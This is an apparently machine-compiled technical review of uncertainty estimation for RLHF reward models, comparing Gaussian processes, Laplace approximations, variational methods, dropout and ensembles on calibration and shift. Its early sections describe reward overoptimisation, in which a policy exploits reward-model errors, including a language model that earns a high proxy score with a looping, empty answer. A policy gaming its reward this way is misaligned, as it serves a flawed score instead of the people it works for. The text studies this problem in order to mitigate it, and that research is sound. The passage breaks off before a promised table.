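# Bayesian Reward Models and Ensembles Compared: Calibration, Exploited Errors and Policy Results

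## Reward predictors, their uncertainty and how it is measured

A reward model, or reward predictor, is a learned function that scores an episode or a response in place of a human judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for turning a pretrained language model into an assistant, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly. The agent or language model trained on these scores is called the policy. Control tasks follow the same scheme, except that the judge scores episodes, such as stretches of a simulated robot's behaviour, and may have time for only a few dozen.

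Human judgement is slow and expensive, so a reward model learns from far fewer cases than the policy will later produce. An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, which doesn't indicate whether the model was trained on thousands of similar comparisons or none. Gaussian processes, Laplace approximations, variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles also estimate how far off the score might be. How useful that estimate is for training the policy depends on how errors in the reward model affect the policy.

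### Why a policy finds the errors

Suppose that a reward model's score is the true reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what a high score is then worth. If both quantities are normally distributed,

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + (s-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

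If the errors average zero and vary as much as the true rewards do, a response that scores two points above average has an expected true reward one point above average. High scores come partly from quality and partly from error, so any search for high scores selects for both, even without information about where the errors are.

In this toy case, more selection still helps, but the true reward rises less than the scores do. With real policies, the true reward can fall past some point, so there must be another cause. Part of it is probably dataset shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. The comparisons used to train the reward model usually come from the starting policy. As training moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, its responses become less like those comparisons, and the reward model's errors on them can be much larger than held-out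 tests indicated. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case. After long training against a small reward model, a language model answered a question about companies that give back to the community with a loop of phrases about compliance, integrity and quality. The small reward model scored this response at 7.1, while a larger model that stood in for human judgement scored it at −0.9.

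Those two scores have names. The proxy reward is the learned reward that the policy optimises, and the gold reward is the stronger model or known function that stands in for the true reward. Gao and colleagues built their experiments on this pairing because measuring the effect with human labels would have cost too much. Their gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of those pairs, and the gold model then scored the policies that came out. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. (The gold model is itself a neural network with quirks of its own, so a policy that does well on gold reward has not necessarily done well by people.)

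To plot such curves one needs a measure of how hard the optimiser has pushed. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$ to the new policy $\pi$, which is the average of $\log[\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)]$ over responses $y$ drawn from $\pi$. The simplest optimiser is best-of-$n$ sampling: draw $n$ responses and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Most studies compute its divergence as

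$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 1.8 nats (units of natural logarithm) at $n=16$. It gives 8.4 nats at $n=12{,}500$, the largest value that Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, could afford. The cost is exponential: each further nat needs nearly three times as many samples.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is nearly exact when no response has a probability above some $\delta$ with $n^2\delta \ll 1$, so that repeated samples are rare. Long free-form answers should mostly satisfy this condition,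 but short factual answers may not.

The alternative is to train the policy by reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that makes many small updates. Here the standard brake is a KL penalty, a charge on the policy for moving away from its starting distribution:

$$R'(q,a) = R(q,a) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a\mid q)}{\pi_0(a\mid q)},$$

for a prompt $q$ and response $a$. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form, $\pi^*(a\mid q) \propto \pi_0(a\mid q)\,e^{R(q,a)/\beta}$, and the exponential explains much of the trouble. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose reward is half a point too high gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight it should have relative to a correctly scored one. An error of half a point the other way makes a response rare, and nobody notices.

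Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows simple curves in $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-$n$ the curve is $d(\alpha-\beta' d)$, which peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta')$ and then falls. For reinforcement learning it is $d(\alpha-\beta'\log d)$. The constants depend on the reward model's size and data. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same effect, so KL values are not comparable between the two methods. In their runs, the KL penalty did no more than early stopping. It kept the policy at a smaller divergence without raising the gold reward at that divergence. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

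The number of labels sets how far optimisation can safely go. Below about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models scarcely beat chance, whatever their size. Going over the same data four times changed nothing in the gold score, while four times as much data improved it substantially. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, turned the dependence into a bound. They treat responses as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, of which a fraction $p$ suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget $K$, no policy can gain more than

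$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

$M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, nothing distinguishes the rest, and the best of $m$ Gaussian draws lies only about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact form $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the reasoning is right, the KL budget should grow like $\log M$, and ten times as many labels would add about 2.3 nats.

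More labels improve the reward model only slowly, and a KL penalty penalizes every departure from the starting policy alike, whether good or bad. An uncertainty estimate could limit the penalty to departures where the reward model lacks data.

### Preference probabilities and two kinds of uncertainty

Most reward models for language learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It turns a difference in reward into the probability that a judge prefers response $y$ to response $y'$:

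$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

From here on, $\sigma(\cdot)$ with an argument means this function. A reward lead of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73, and a lead of 0.3 to 0.57. Training picks the weights that make the observed choices most likely. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction. This causes a practical problem for ensembles.

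A prediction of 0.5 can mean two quite different things. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty from having too little data, which more labels would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the labels themselves, and more data does not remove it. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of the reward model and $Y$ for the label on a pair $X$, the total variance splits exactly:

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid X] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,\theta]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid X,\theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

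If two equally plausible reward models put the probability at 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, with an epistemic part of 0.16 and an aleatoric part of 0.09. If both put it at 0.5, the average is the same, but the epistemic part is zero and the aleatoric part is 0.25. A human label reduces uncertainty a good deal when the models disagree and hardly at all when they agree.

Kendall and Gal (2017) found in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that their vision models' epistemic uncertainty shrank as the training set grew and rose considerably on images unlike those in training. Aleatoric uncertainty stayed roughly constant, as the definitions require. This matters for reward models that output a mean and a variance for each response, because the variance describes noise in judgements and there is no particular reason for it to rise on unfamiliar responses.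 *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, points out that the plain Bradley–Terry model puts all label noise in the random choice between responses. Any uncertainty left in the reward is therefore epistemic.

### Calibration and the ranking of errors

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the comparisons to which a model gives 70%, about 70% should come out as predicted. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency over bins of predictions. With $n$ predictions sorted into bins $B_b$,

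$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_b)-\mathrm{conf}(B_b)\big|,$$

where acc is the share of correct predictions in a bin and conf the mean stated confidence. Say a reward model makes 600 predictions at 0.6, of which 57% prove right, and 400 at 0.9, of which 80% do. Its ECE is $0.6\times0.03+0.4\times0.10=0.058$. For preferences there is a wrinkle, because which response comes first in a pair is arbitrary. *RewardUQ* therefore enters every pair in both orders before binning.

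Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, stress that the binned figure is an approximation and that no method can estimate the true value with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions about the data. Differences of about 0.01 between studies that bin differently probably deserve little weight.

A model can also have low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify errors. If a model is right 70% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every pair, its ECE is zero, but its confidence is the same for correct and incorrect predictions. A model with the same accuracy that assigns 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.98 whenever it is wrong is poorly calibrated, yet a threshold at 0.985 finds every error. The ability to distinguish errors from correct predictions is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which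 here is the probability that a randomly chosen error has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct prediction. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of sentiment analysis, also tests whether acting on the flagged cases improves the final decision. A system may do well on calibration, error ranking or this last test while doing badly on the others. For reward models, the last test matters most because the final decision is the policy.

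Measurements in other fields support the separation between calibration and ranking. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical image encoders, recalibrated its models after training and cut ECE by 54–77%, while AUROC for the diagnoses hardly changed. The general reason, given in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), is that a recalibration that preserves order does not change the ranking error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes a small exception, which is that temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, can reorder cases slightly when there are many classes.

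Dividing every reward by the same constant greater than 1 moves all the preference probabilities towards 0.5, which may lower the expected calibration error (ECE). It doesn't change the order of the responses, so best-of-$n$ picks the same response as before. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxy reward models this way after their experiments and note that it has no effect on best-of-$n$.

A more direct way to test an uncertainty estimate is to rank test cases by it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) does this and measures the reward model's error on the less uncertain half. If the estimate is good, that error should be well below the error on a random half. However, this test usually runs on ordinary held-out data, and a policy moves away from such data as it is optimised. How the five families behave outside that data depends on how each produces its variance.

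### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model over functions whose predictive variance grows with distance from the labelled data. It starts from a kernel $k(x,x')$, a formula for how strongly the rewards of two inputs go together. Let $K$ hold the kernel values among the labelled inputs, $k_x$ the values between a new input $x$ and the labelled ones, $\mathbf{y}$ the labels and $s^2$ the noise variance. The posterior mean and variance are

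$$m(x)=k_x^\top (K+s^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad v(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^\top (K+s^2 I)^{-1}k_x.$$

The labels appear only in the mean. The variance depends on where the labelled points lie, whatever their values.

An example with one labelled episode shows the behaviour. The episode is at $x=0$ with reward 1, the kernel is the squared exponential $k(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ with unit variance and length scale 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. At $x=0$ the mean is $1/1.1=0.909$ and the variance is $1-1/1.1=0.091$. At $x=1$ the kernel value is 0.607, which gives a mean of 0.551 and a variance of 0.666. At $x=3$ the kernel value is 0.011, the mean is 0.010, and the variance is 0.9999, almost its prior value of 1. A second label at $x=0$ would reduce the variance there from 0.091 to 0.048 but would not change the label noise variance of 0.1.

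Far from the data, then, the mean returns to its prior value of zero and the variance to its maximum. A policy that maximises this mean has no reason to move to $x=3$, but only because zero is lower than the predicted reward at $x=0$. Had the labelled episode scored −1, the mean would be −0.909 at $x=0$ and −0.010 at $x=3$, and the policy would prefer $x=3$. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean would reverse that preference only if the multiple exceeded about 0.99. The choice of prior mean, which most people leave at its default, can therefore determine whether the model is cautious.

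A kernel also needs a sensible distance between inputs, which raw text does not supply, so language versions use embeddings, the vectors that a network computes from a text. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) models the reward as $\phi^\top w$ plus Gaussian noise, where $\phi$ is the embedding and the weights $w$ have a Gaussian prior. This is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. The posterior still has a closed form because the labels are numbers; if they were comparisons, it would have to be approximated.

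### Laplace approximations

A Laplace approximation is a Gaussian fitted around the trained weights, with its width set by the curvature of the loss. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, set it out for preference learning. Ordinary regularised training finds the most probable weights $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$. A second-order expansion of the loss around them has no first-order term, since the slope at a minimum is zero, and what is left is the exponent of a Gaussian:

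$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\approx\mathcal{N}(\theta_{\text{MAP}},\,H^{-1}),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Where the loss curves steeply, the data pin the weights down and the Gaussian is narrow. Where it is flat, many weights would have done as well.

The cheapest version treats only the last layer this way. The reward is $\theta^\top z$ for an embedding $z$, and *RewardUQ* gives the curvature and the resulting uncertainty as

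$$H=\sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top+\lambda I,\qquad u(x,y)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}.$$

Here $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses in pair $i$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior. The uncertainty is large when a response's embedding points in a direction along which no labelled pair differed. The weight $w_i$ is 0.25 for a pair the model predicts at 50% and 0.0099 for one it predicts at 99%, so near-certain pairs contribute little. *RewardUQ* drops these weights to avoid recomputation, so every pair counts equally.

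There is a real guarantee here. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLU), the commonest kind of piecewise linear network, become arbitrarily confident as one moves away from the data in almost any direction. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved for two-class problems that a Gaussian over the last layer alone is enough to stop this. With weight mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, confidence far from the data stays below

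$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. The proof rests on both the score and its standard deviation growing in proportion to distance, so that their ratio levels off.

This bound protects a policy less than it appears to, because it applies to a probability, while best-of-$n$ ranks responses by reward. The mean reward is still the old network's score and still grows without limit. Kristiadi and colleagues count it as an advantage that the approximation does not move the decision boundary, but it also does not change which response has the highest mean. The uncertainty therefore has to enter the score explicitly as a penalty. The form of the penalty matters because, as an embedding is scaled up, the standard deviation grows linearly, like the mean, while the variance grows quadratically and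 eventually outweighs the mean. Yang and colleagues tried both standard-deviation and variance penalties.

The other weakness is the embedding. If the network maps an odd response onto the same vectors as normal ones, no calculation in the last layer can recover the difference. Xiang, Li and Lu call this feature collapse and argue that the common way of fine-tuning language models encourages it (*Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, 2026).

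A common way to fine-tune a model is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ of size $d_{\text{out}}\times d_{\text{in}}$ and trains a correction $BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. This reduces the number of trainable weights from $d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}$ to $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ (*Bayesian-LoRA*, 2026). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r=8$, that is 65,536 instead of 16.8 million.

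Yang and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation to all the adapter weights. They train the reward model as usual, compute the covariance $\Sigma$ of the adapter weights, and treat the network as linear near its trained state. Each score then becomes a Gaussian with the original score as its mean and variance

$$\Lambda(x,y)=\nabla_\theta r(x,y)^\top\,\Sigma\,\nabla_\theta r(x,y).$$

A response's score is uncertain if it changes sharply when the model's weights change in ways that the data constrain only weakly. Because adapters sit throughout the network, this method captures more uncertainty than one limited to the last layer. Xiang and colleagues object that any Laplace approximation describes only the neighbourhood of one solution, and that ordinary training may have ended at a point where the local curvature is a poor guide to uncertainty. The approximation also leaves out quite different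 weights that fit the comparisons equally well.

### Variational inference and dropout

Variational inference fits a simple distribution over weights or rewards to approximate the Bayesian posterior. It does so during training, whereas Laplace does it afterwards. One chooses a family of distributions $q(\theta)$, typically Gaussians, and maximises the evidence lower bound,

$$\mathcal{L}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

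The expectation is higher when $q$ favours weights that explain the labels, and the KL term penalises divergence from the prior $p$. If the labels do not constrain a weight, its distribution under $q$ stays close to the prior and therefore wide.

The choice of family strongly affects the posterior. Treating every adapter weight as an independent Gaussian ignores correlations and tends to make the posterior too narrow. Two recent designs simplify further. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) ties the noise together so that an adapter of rank $r$ has only $r$ free uncertainty settings. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) abandons Gaussians, citing their optimisation overhead, and places a random on/off switch on each of the $r$ components. Xiang and colleagues keep a full covariance but confine it to the last layer, and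 they constrain the adapter so that embeddings of different inputs stay apart. The bound has no term for distance from the data, so how any of these methods behaves far from the data depends on the family and the features.

Monte Carlo dropout is older and simpler. Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. Leave it on afterwards, repeat the prediction $K$ times with different random masks $m^{(k)}$, and use the spread as the uncertainty:

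$$\bar r=\frac1K\sum_k r(x,y;m^{(k)}),\qquad u^2=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k\big(r(x,y;m^{(k)})-\bar r\big)^2.$$

Dropout variance can be a misleading measure of uncertainty, even for a linear reward. If the reward is $\sum_i\theta_i z_i$ and dropout removes each term with probability $p$, rescaling the rest to keep the mean, the variance over masks is $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i\theta_i^2z_i^2$. The number and location of the labels affect this variance only through the trained weights. A response well supported by the training data but with large activations can therefore look more uncertain than one unlike the training data with small activations.

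*Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) reports that, on small synthetic problems, Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks grew less certain away from the training points, both in the gaps between them and beyond them, while dropout gave nearly uniform uncertainty across the whole input space. The result may not carry over to a deep language model, where dropout masks can interact in more ways, but it is a reason to check dropout's uncertainty estimates rather than assume they work.

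### Ensembles

An ensemble is several separately trained reward models whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. The formulas are the same as for dropout, with $K$ trained models in place of $K$ masks. Coste and colleagues use five models, all trained on the same data with the same settings. Only the random seed differs, which changes the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. They did not give each model a different subset of the data, because training on less data makes each model worse.

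This procedure also has no explicit measure of distance from the data. Members disagree on an unusual response if their random differences happen to make them extrapolate differently. Ensembles that need less compute share more of the network, which leaves less room for such differences. An ensemble of adapters shares the frozen pretrained network. An ensemble of heads shares every layer but the last few, so all its members receive the same embedding and miss whatever it leaves out. To keep the heads different, *RewardUQ* adds a loss term that keeps each one near its own random starting point.

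Bradley–Terry determines rewards only up to an additive constant, so two ensemble members can predict the same preference for every comparison while one scores everything three points higher. A naive variance across members would then be large even though they agree. A further term removes this offset by pulling each member's rewards towards zero.

Epistemic uncertainty should be highest when a large network is trained on few labels. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) measured it with ensembles and with dropout on the CIFAR10 image set, and found that it dipped in that case. This is worrying for reward modelling, which normally trains a large pretrained network on few labels. But the paper tested image classifiers trained from scratch, so the dip may not carry over to language models.

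The families differ in price at least as much as in principle:

| Method | To fit | To score one response |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, $n$ labels | About $n^3$ operations | About $n^2$ operations for the variance |
| Laplace, last layer | One model and a $d\times d$ matrix | One pass and about $d^2$ operations |
| Laplace, adapters | One model and the curvature over adapter weights | One pass and one gradient |
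| Variational, last layer | One joint training run | One pass and several cheap last-layer evaluations |
| Variational, adapters | One joint training run | Several full passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One model | $K$ passes, or one if only the last layer has dropout |
| Ensemble of full models | $K$ models | $K$ passes, $K$ models in memory |
| Ensemble of adapters | $K$ adapters | $K$ passes, one large network in memory |
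| Ensemble of heads | $K$ small heads | One pass and $K$ small heads |

The scoring column matters most in practice. Best-of-$n$ with 12,500 samples for each of 1,000 prompts requires 12.5 million scores, so a method that needs ten passes per score requires 125 million passes.

### From uncertainty to a decision

People use these estimates in three ways, which can conflict. They can penalise uncertain responses so that the policy avoids them, choose which pairs to send to human judges, or add a bonus for uncertainty so that the policy tries unfamiliar behaviour and the judges see it. In the earlier example, with one episode labelled 1 at $x=0$, subtracting one standard deviation from the mean gives 0.61 at $x=0$ and −0.99 at $x=3$, so a cautious policy stays at $x=0$. Adding two standard deviations gives 1.51 and 2.01, so an exploring policy moves to $x=3$. A new label is also more useful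 at $x=3$, where it would reduce the variance from 1 to 0.091, than at $x=0$, where it would reduce it by less than 0.05.

The three uses of an uncertainty estimate have different requirements. Label selection needs only the epistemic part, because otherwise the labeling budget goes to pairs that judges will always disagree on. Penalties need the estimate to be high on exactly the responses that the reward model overrates. An estimate that is right only on average could therefore work tolerably for label selection but fail as a penalty.

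For penalties, Coste and colleagues compare three ways of turning several reward estimates $R_1,\dots,R_k$ into one score. Mean scoring takes their average. Worst-case scoring takes their minimum, $\min_i R_i$. Variance-penalised scoring takes the average minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. Only the last has a setting to tune, and for best-of-$n$ they found $\lambda=0.5$ to work best. (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula.)

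Suppose that five reward models score two responses as follows.

| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − ½ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, −0.6 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Response B | 1.2, 1.3, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.005 | 1.20 |

Mean scoring picks A. The minimum picks B, and so does the mean minus half the variance. The penalised rule changes its choice once $\lambda$ passes about 0.21. (The variances here divide by $k-1$. Coste and colleagues divide by $k$, which lowers A's variance to 1.12 and moves the switch to about 0.27.)

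B may still be the wrong choice. If A is flattery that four of the five models overrate, the fifth model's low score rightly steers the policy away from it. If A is excellent and the fifth model underrates it, choosing B loses at least 0.3 points of reward. The scores are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the scores can distinguish them. Pessimism assumes that overestimates do more harm than missed opportunities, which is reasonable when an optimiser favours overestimated responses.

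The penalty is also noisy because the variance estimate is noisy. Hahami and colleagues calculate that, for Gaussian scores, a variance estimated from $k$ members has a relative error of $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$. This is about 71% for five members, and reducing it to 10% would take about 200. The multiple of the variance used in the penalty also does not carry over between reward models on different scales, because doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

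If the one member that scored A at −0.6 in the example had given it 2.0 like the others, A would have won under all three rules, whatever its true quality. Ensemble members do often share their errors.

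## Prediction benchmarks under dataset shift outside reward learning

Researchers tested most of these methods on classifiers before anyone used them on reward models. A classifier's errors are easy to count, so researchers could compare many methods on many kinds of shifted data. Those comparisons led them to expect that ensembles would do best, which recent results on language models only partly support.

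### The 2019 comparison

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on data that grew steadily less like their training data. They compared an ordinary network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and variational inference. They also included versions of dropout and variational inference that use less computation by treating only the last layer as uncertain.

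The main tests used two image sets, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). The team applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths, which gave 80 shifted versions of each test set. They also rotated and translated the handwritten digits of MNIST. In Criteo, 37 million records of online ads and clicks, they replaced categorical features with random values at increasing rates.

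The table gives the ECE over the shifted versions. A quarter of the versions had errors above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median | upper quartile | ImageNet: median | upper quartile | Criteo: median | upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
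| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Dropout, last layer | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
| Variational | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Variational, last layer | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.162 |

On CIFAR-10, ensembles, dropout and temperature scaling are within 0.015 of one another at the median, and ensembles do clearly better only at the upper quartile. Extra capacity doesn't seem to explain this advantage, since ordinary and dropout networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy shift. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit of ensembles of fifty.

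The ranking of methods varied more across datasets and metrics than its reputation suggests. On Criteo, dropout had the best ECE and ensembles had about the same ECE as an ordinary network, but ensembles had the best median Brier score (0.366, against 0.385 for the ordinary network). The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so it also depends on how well a model tells cases apart. On MNIST, variational inference had the worst accuracy on clean digits but the best Brier score under heavy shift. Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet, however, and it failed on Criteo. They warn that the ranking on MNIST does not represent the rankings on the other datasets.

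They also write that both last-layer methods did worse than an ordinary network on the shifted images. That roughly matches the CIFAR-10 results, but on ImageNet last-layer dropout had a lower median ECE than the ordinary network (0.071 against 0.102).

### Why temperature scaling failed, and when

Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by a constant $T$ and fits $T$ on held-out data from the training distribution. Suppose a two-class model gives a raw output of 2, which means 88% confidence, and such predictions are right 79% of the time. Setting $T=1.5$ lowers their confidence to 79%, which matches their accuracy. If blur then reduces the accuracy of these predictions to 60%, their confidence stays at 79%, because $T$ doesn't depend on the input. An ensemble's confidence may fall on blurred inputs, because averaging its members' predictions lowers confidence when they disagree.

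In this example the scaled model is still better than the unscaled one, which would output 88%. The image results follow the same pattern. On Criteo, however, temperature scaling fitted on unshifted data made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a seemingly similar result for language models. A calibrator based on token probabilities had low ECE on data like its calibration set, but when moved between mathematics datasets, it did worse than the raw token probabilities it was meant to correct. The proposed explanation is that the relationship between token probability and agreement changes from one dataset to another.

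### Where Gaussian processes fitted in

Gaussian processes are nearly absent from these benchmarks, mostly for practical reasons. Ovadia and colleagues explored scalable versions but found them difficult to train on Criteo's 37 million examples or ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They fit one as the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network, with a separate process for each class. Each process used 100 inducing points, which are representative inputs used in place of the whole training set. The computation therefore depends on the cube of 100 rather than the cube of the number of labelled examples.

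This version did no better than last-layer dropout or last-layer variational inference. That result is weak evidence against Gaussian processes as reward models, because the version was approximate and took its features from a network already trained on clean photographs. With a few dozen labelled episodes, a reward model can use the exact Gaussian process formulas and hand-chosen inputs.

A Laplace approximation offers an indirect way in. If one treats a network as linear in its weights near the trained solution, a Gaussian prior with variance $\gamma^2$ on each weight implies a Gaussian process over its outputs with kernel

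$$k(x,x')=\gamma^2 J(x)J(x')^\top,$$

where $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Two inputs then count as similar if the same small changes in the weights would move both outputs. Distance from the data is therefore distance in the network's own gradients, and the variance need not grow with distance in any sense that a person would recognise.

### Laplace against ensembles

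*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Laplace approximations, which Ovadia and colleagues did not test, on rotated MNIST and corrupted CIFAR-10. It compared them with ensembles, variational inference, a sampling method based on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through during training.

Daxberger and colleagues used two Laplace versions, both limited to the last layer. The default had the lowest ECE on unshifted data. The other, which estimates curvature from the gradients at the training labels, did best under shift but slightly worse than the default on unshifted data. This makes it hard to attribute the poor 2019 last-layer results to the last-layer restriction alone. However, Daxberger and colleagues had chosen the second version because it was the most robust to shift of many they compared on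 standard image benchmarks, while they ran the competing methods with the settings recommended in the original papers.

Their test of unfamiliar images is more informative for reward modelling. It records mean confidence on images from other datasets, and the AUROC for telling those images from familiar ones. For networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Mean confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC |
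|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.1% | 0.921 |
| Ensemble | 65.4% | 0.940 |
| Variational | 58.8% | 0.887 |
| Laplace, default | 69.0% | 0.922 |
| Laplace, shift-robust | 55.7% | 0.924 |

The shift-robust Laplace version cut confidence by 20 points but hardly improved the separation between familiar and unfamiliar images, so it must have become less confident on familiar images too. The ensemble cut confidence by about half as much and separated the two groups better. A penalty on uncertain responses depends on this separation.

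Daxberger and colleagues also tested last-layer Laplace on five datasets from WILDS, a collection of naturally occurring shifts, such as tissue slides from new hospitals and product reviews by new users. Last-layer Laplace was much better calibrated than the ordinary networks and about as well calibrated as ensembles and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling therefore does not always fail on shifted data.

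*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) combines the approaches. It repeats the CIFAR-10 corruption test with ten separately trained models per method. Fitting a SWAG Gaussian around each model and drawing 20 samples from each Gaussian gave lower ECE than a plain ensemble at high corruption.

### Language models in 2026

These studies used fairly small networks, mostly trained from scratch. Language reward models are usually built by training a small adapter on a large pretrained network. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods in that setting, on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and on versions that also take images as input.

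The methods include plain adapters with and without weight decay, temperature scaling, dropout, ensembles of ten adapters and a Laplace approximation over the adapter weights. BLoB uses variational inference to learn a Gaussian over one of the two adapter matrices. ScalaBL does the same for a much smaller vector, whose length is the adapter's rank. TFB starts from a trained adapter and widens a Gaussian around it until the training loss rises by more than a small tolerance. There is no Gaussian process baseline.

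For one set of tests, Samplawski and colleagues trained on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested on five harder subjects from the MMLU examination benchmark: biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics. The last three columns below show the ECE averaged over the five subjects.

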